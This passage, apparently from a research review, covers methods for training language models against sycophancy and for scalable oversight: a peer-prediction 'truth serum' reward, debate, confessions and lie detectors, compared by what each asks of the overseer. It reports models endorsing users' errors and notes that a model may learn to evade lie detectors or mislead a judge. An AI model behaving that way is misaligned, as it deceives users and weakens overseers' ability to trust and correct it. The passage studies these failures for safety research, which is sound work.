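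Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, an honest response earns more on average than a sycophantic one if the predictions have adjusted and sycophancy affects only the answers. They do not prove that training will reach this state. A group that always reports its beliefs also earns the same reward as one that always reports the opposite, so the method depends on the model being mostly honest at the start.

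In the main test, on SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, the user's opinion changed 23% of answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model on the correct answers gave similar results. But on the same test, the reward did not reduce sycophancy in three of the four other models, one of which had started with much less of it. On a test with repeated objections, all five models held their position longer on average, although the improvement was clear for only three.

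The theory does not fully explain these results. Rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full reward, even though the prediction score does not depend on the answer given. A related method with a stronger theoretical guarantee did not reduce sycophancy. Each experiment ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Even if the method works as intended, it rewards the model for reporting what it already believes. It can address the failures that Tang and colleagues found, in which a model's reasoning contained the right answer but its reply endorsed the user's mistake. It can't correct a false belief that most of the responses share. In the example, if the statement had been true, the same reward would have strengthened the wrong answer.

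### What each method asks of the overseer

These methods reduce the overseer's work in different ways, and a more capable model does not strain them all equally.

| Method | What the overseer must supply | What changes as the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge who checks objections and resists false ones | The critic finds more faults but can also mislead the judge more skilfully |
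| Prover-verifier training | Problems with known answers | Developers need harder solved problems |
| Confessions | A grader with some chance of finding each fault | The incentive to confess weakens if faults become harder to find |
| Lie detectors | Reliable examples of lies, and a detector that catches nearly all of them | Detection may improve, but so may the model's ability to learn what it misses |
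| Truth serum | No answers, but a model that starts out mostly honest | Its beliefs may become more accurate, but unanimous groups give it nothing to learn from |

The truth serum is the only one of these methods that requires no judgement about the answers, but it also gives the least protection against a shared mistake. If all 64 responses confidently agree, they earn the same reward and training changes nothing, whether they agree on the truth or on the user's error. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since somebody must first identify which of the user's beliefs are false.

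Debate offers the best prospect of keeping pace because the critic improves along with the policy, but it still depends on the judge's abilities. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight, including debate. All four succeeded less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger system grew, though debate did best for a gap of a given size. This suggests that developers would need to improve their judges regularly, perhaps by using each generation of models to judge the next, and that faults in one generation's judgement could affect the next generation's training.

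Researchers could test whether that is enough by keeping one judge fixed and using it to train policies of increasing ability by each method. They would use questions with known answers, including many that the judge alone usually gets wrong, and continue training well after the judge's approval levels off. If stronger policies stayed truthful for as much of the training as weaker ones, the optimists would have good reason to think that the feedback can keep more capable policies truthful. If each stronger policy began to lose accuracy earlier in training, the sceptics would be right that the method only postpones the problem, and the results would also show how quickly judges have to improve.
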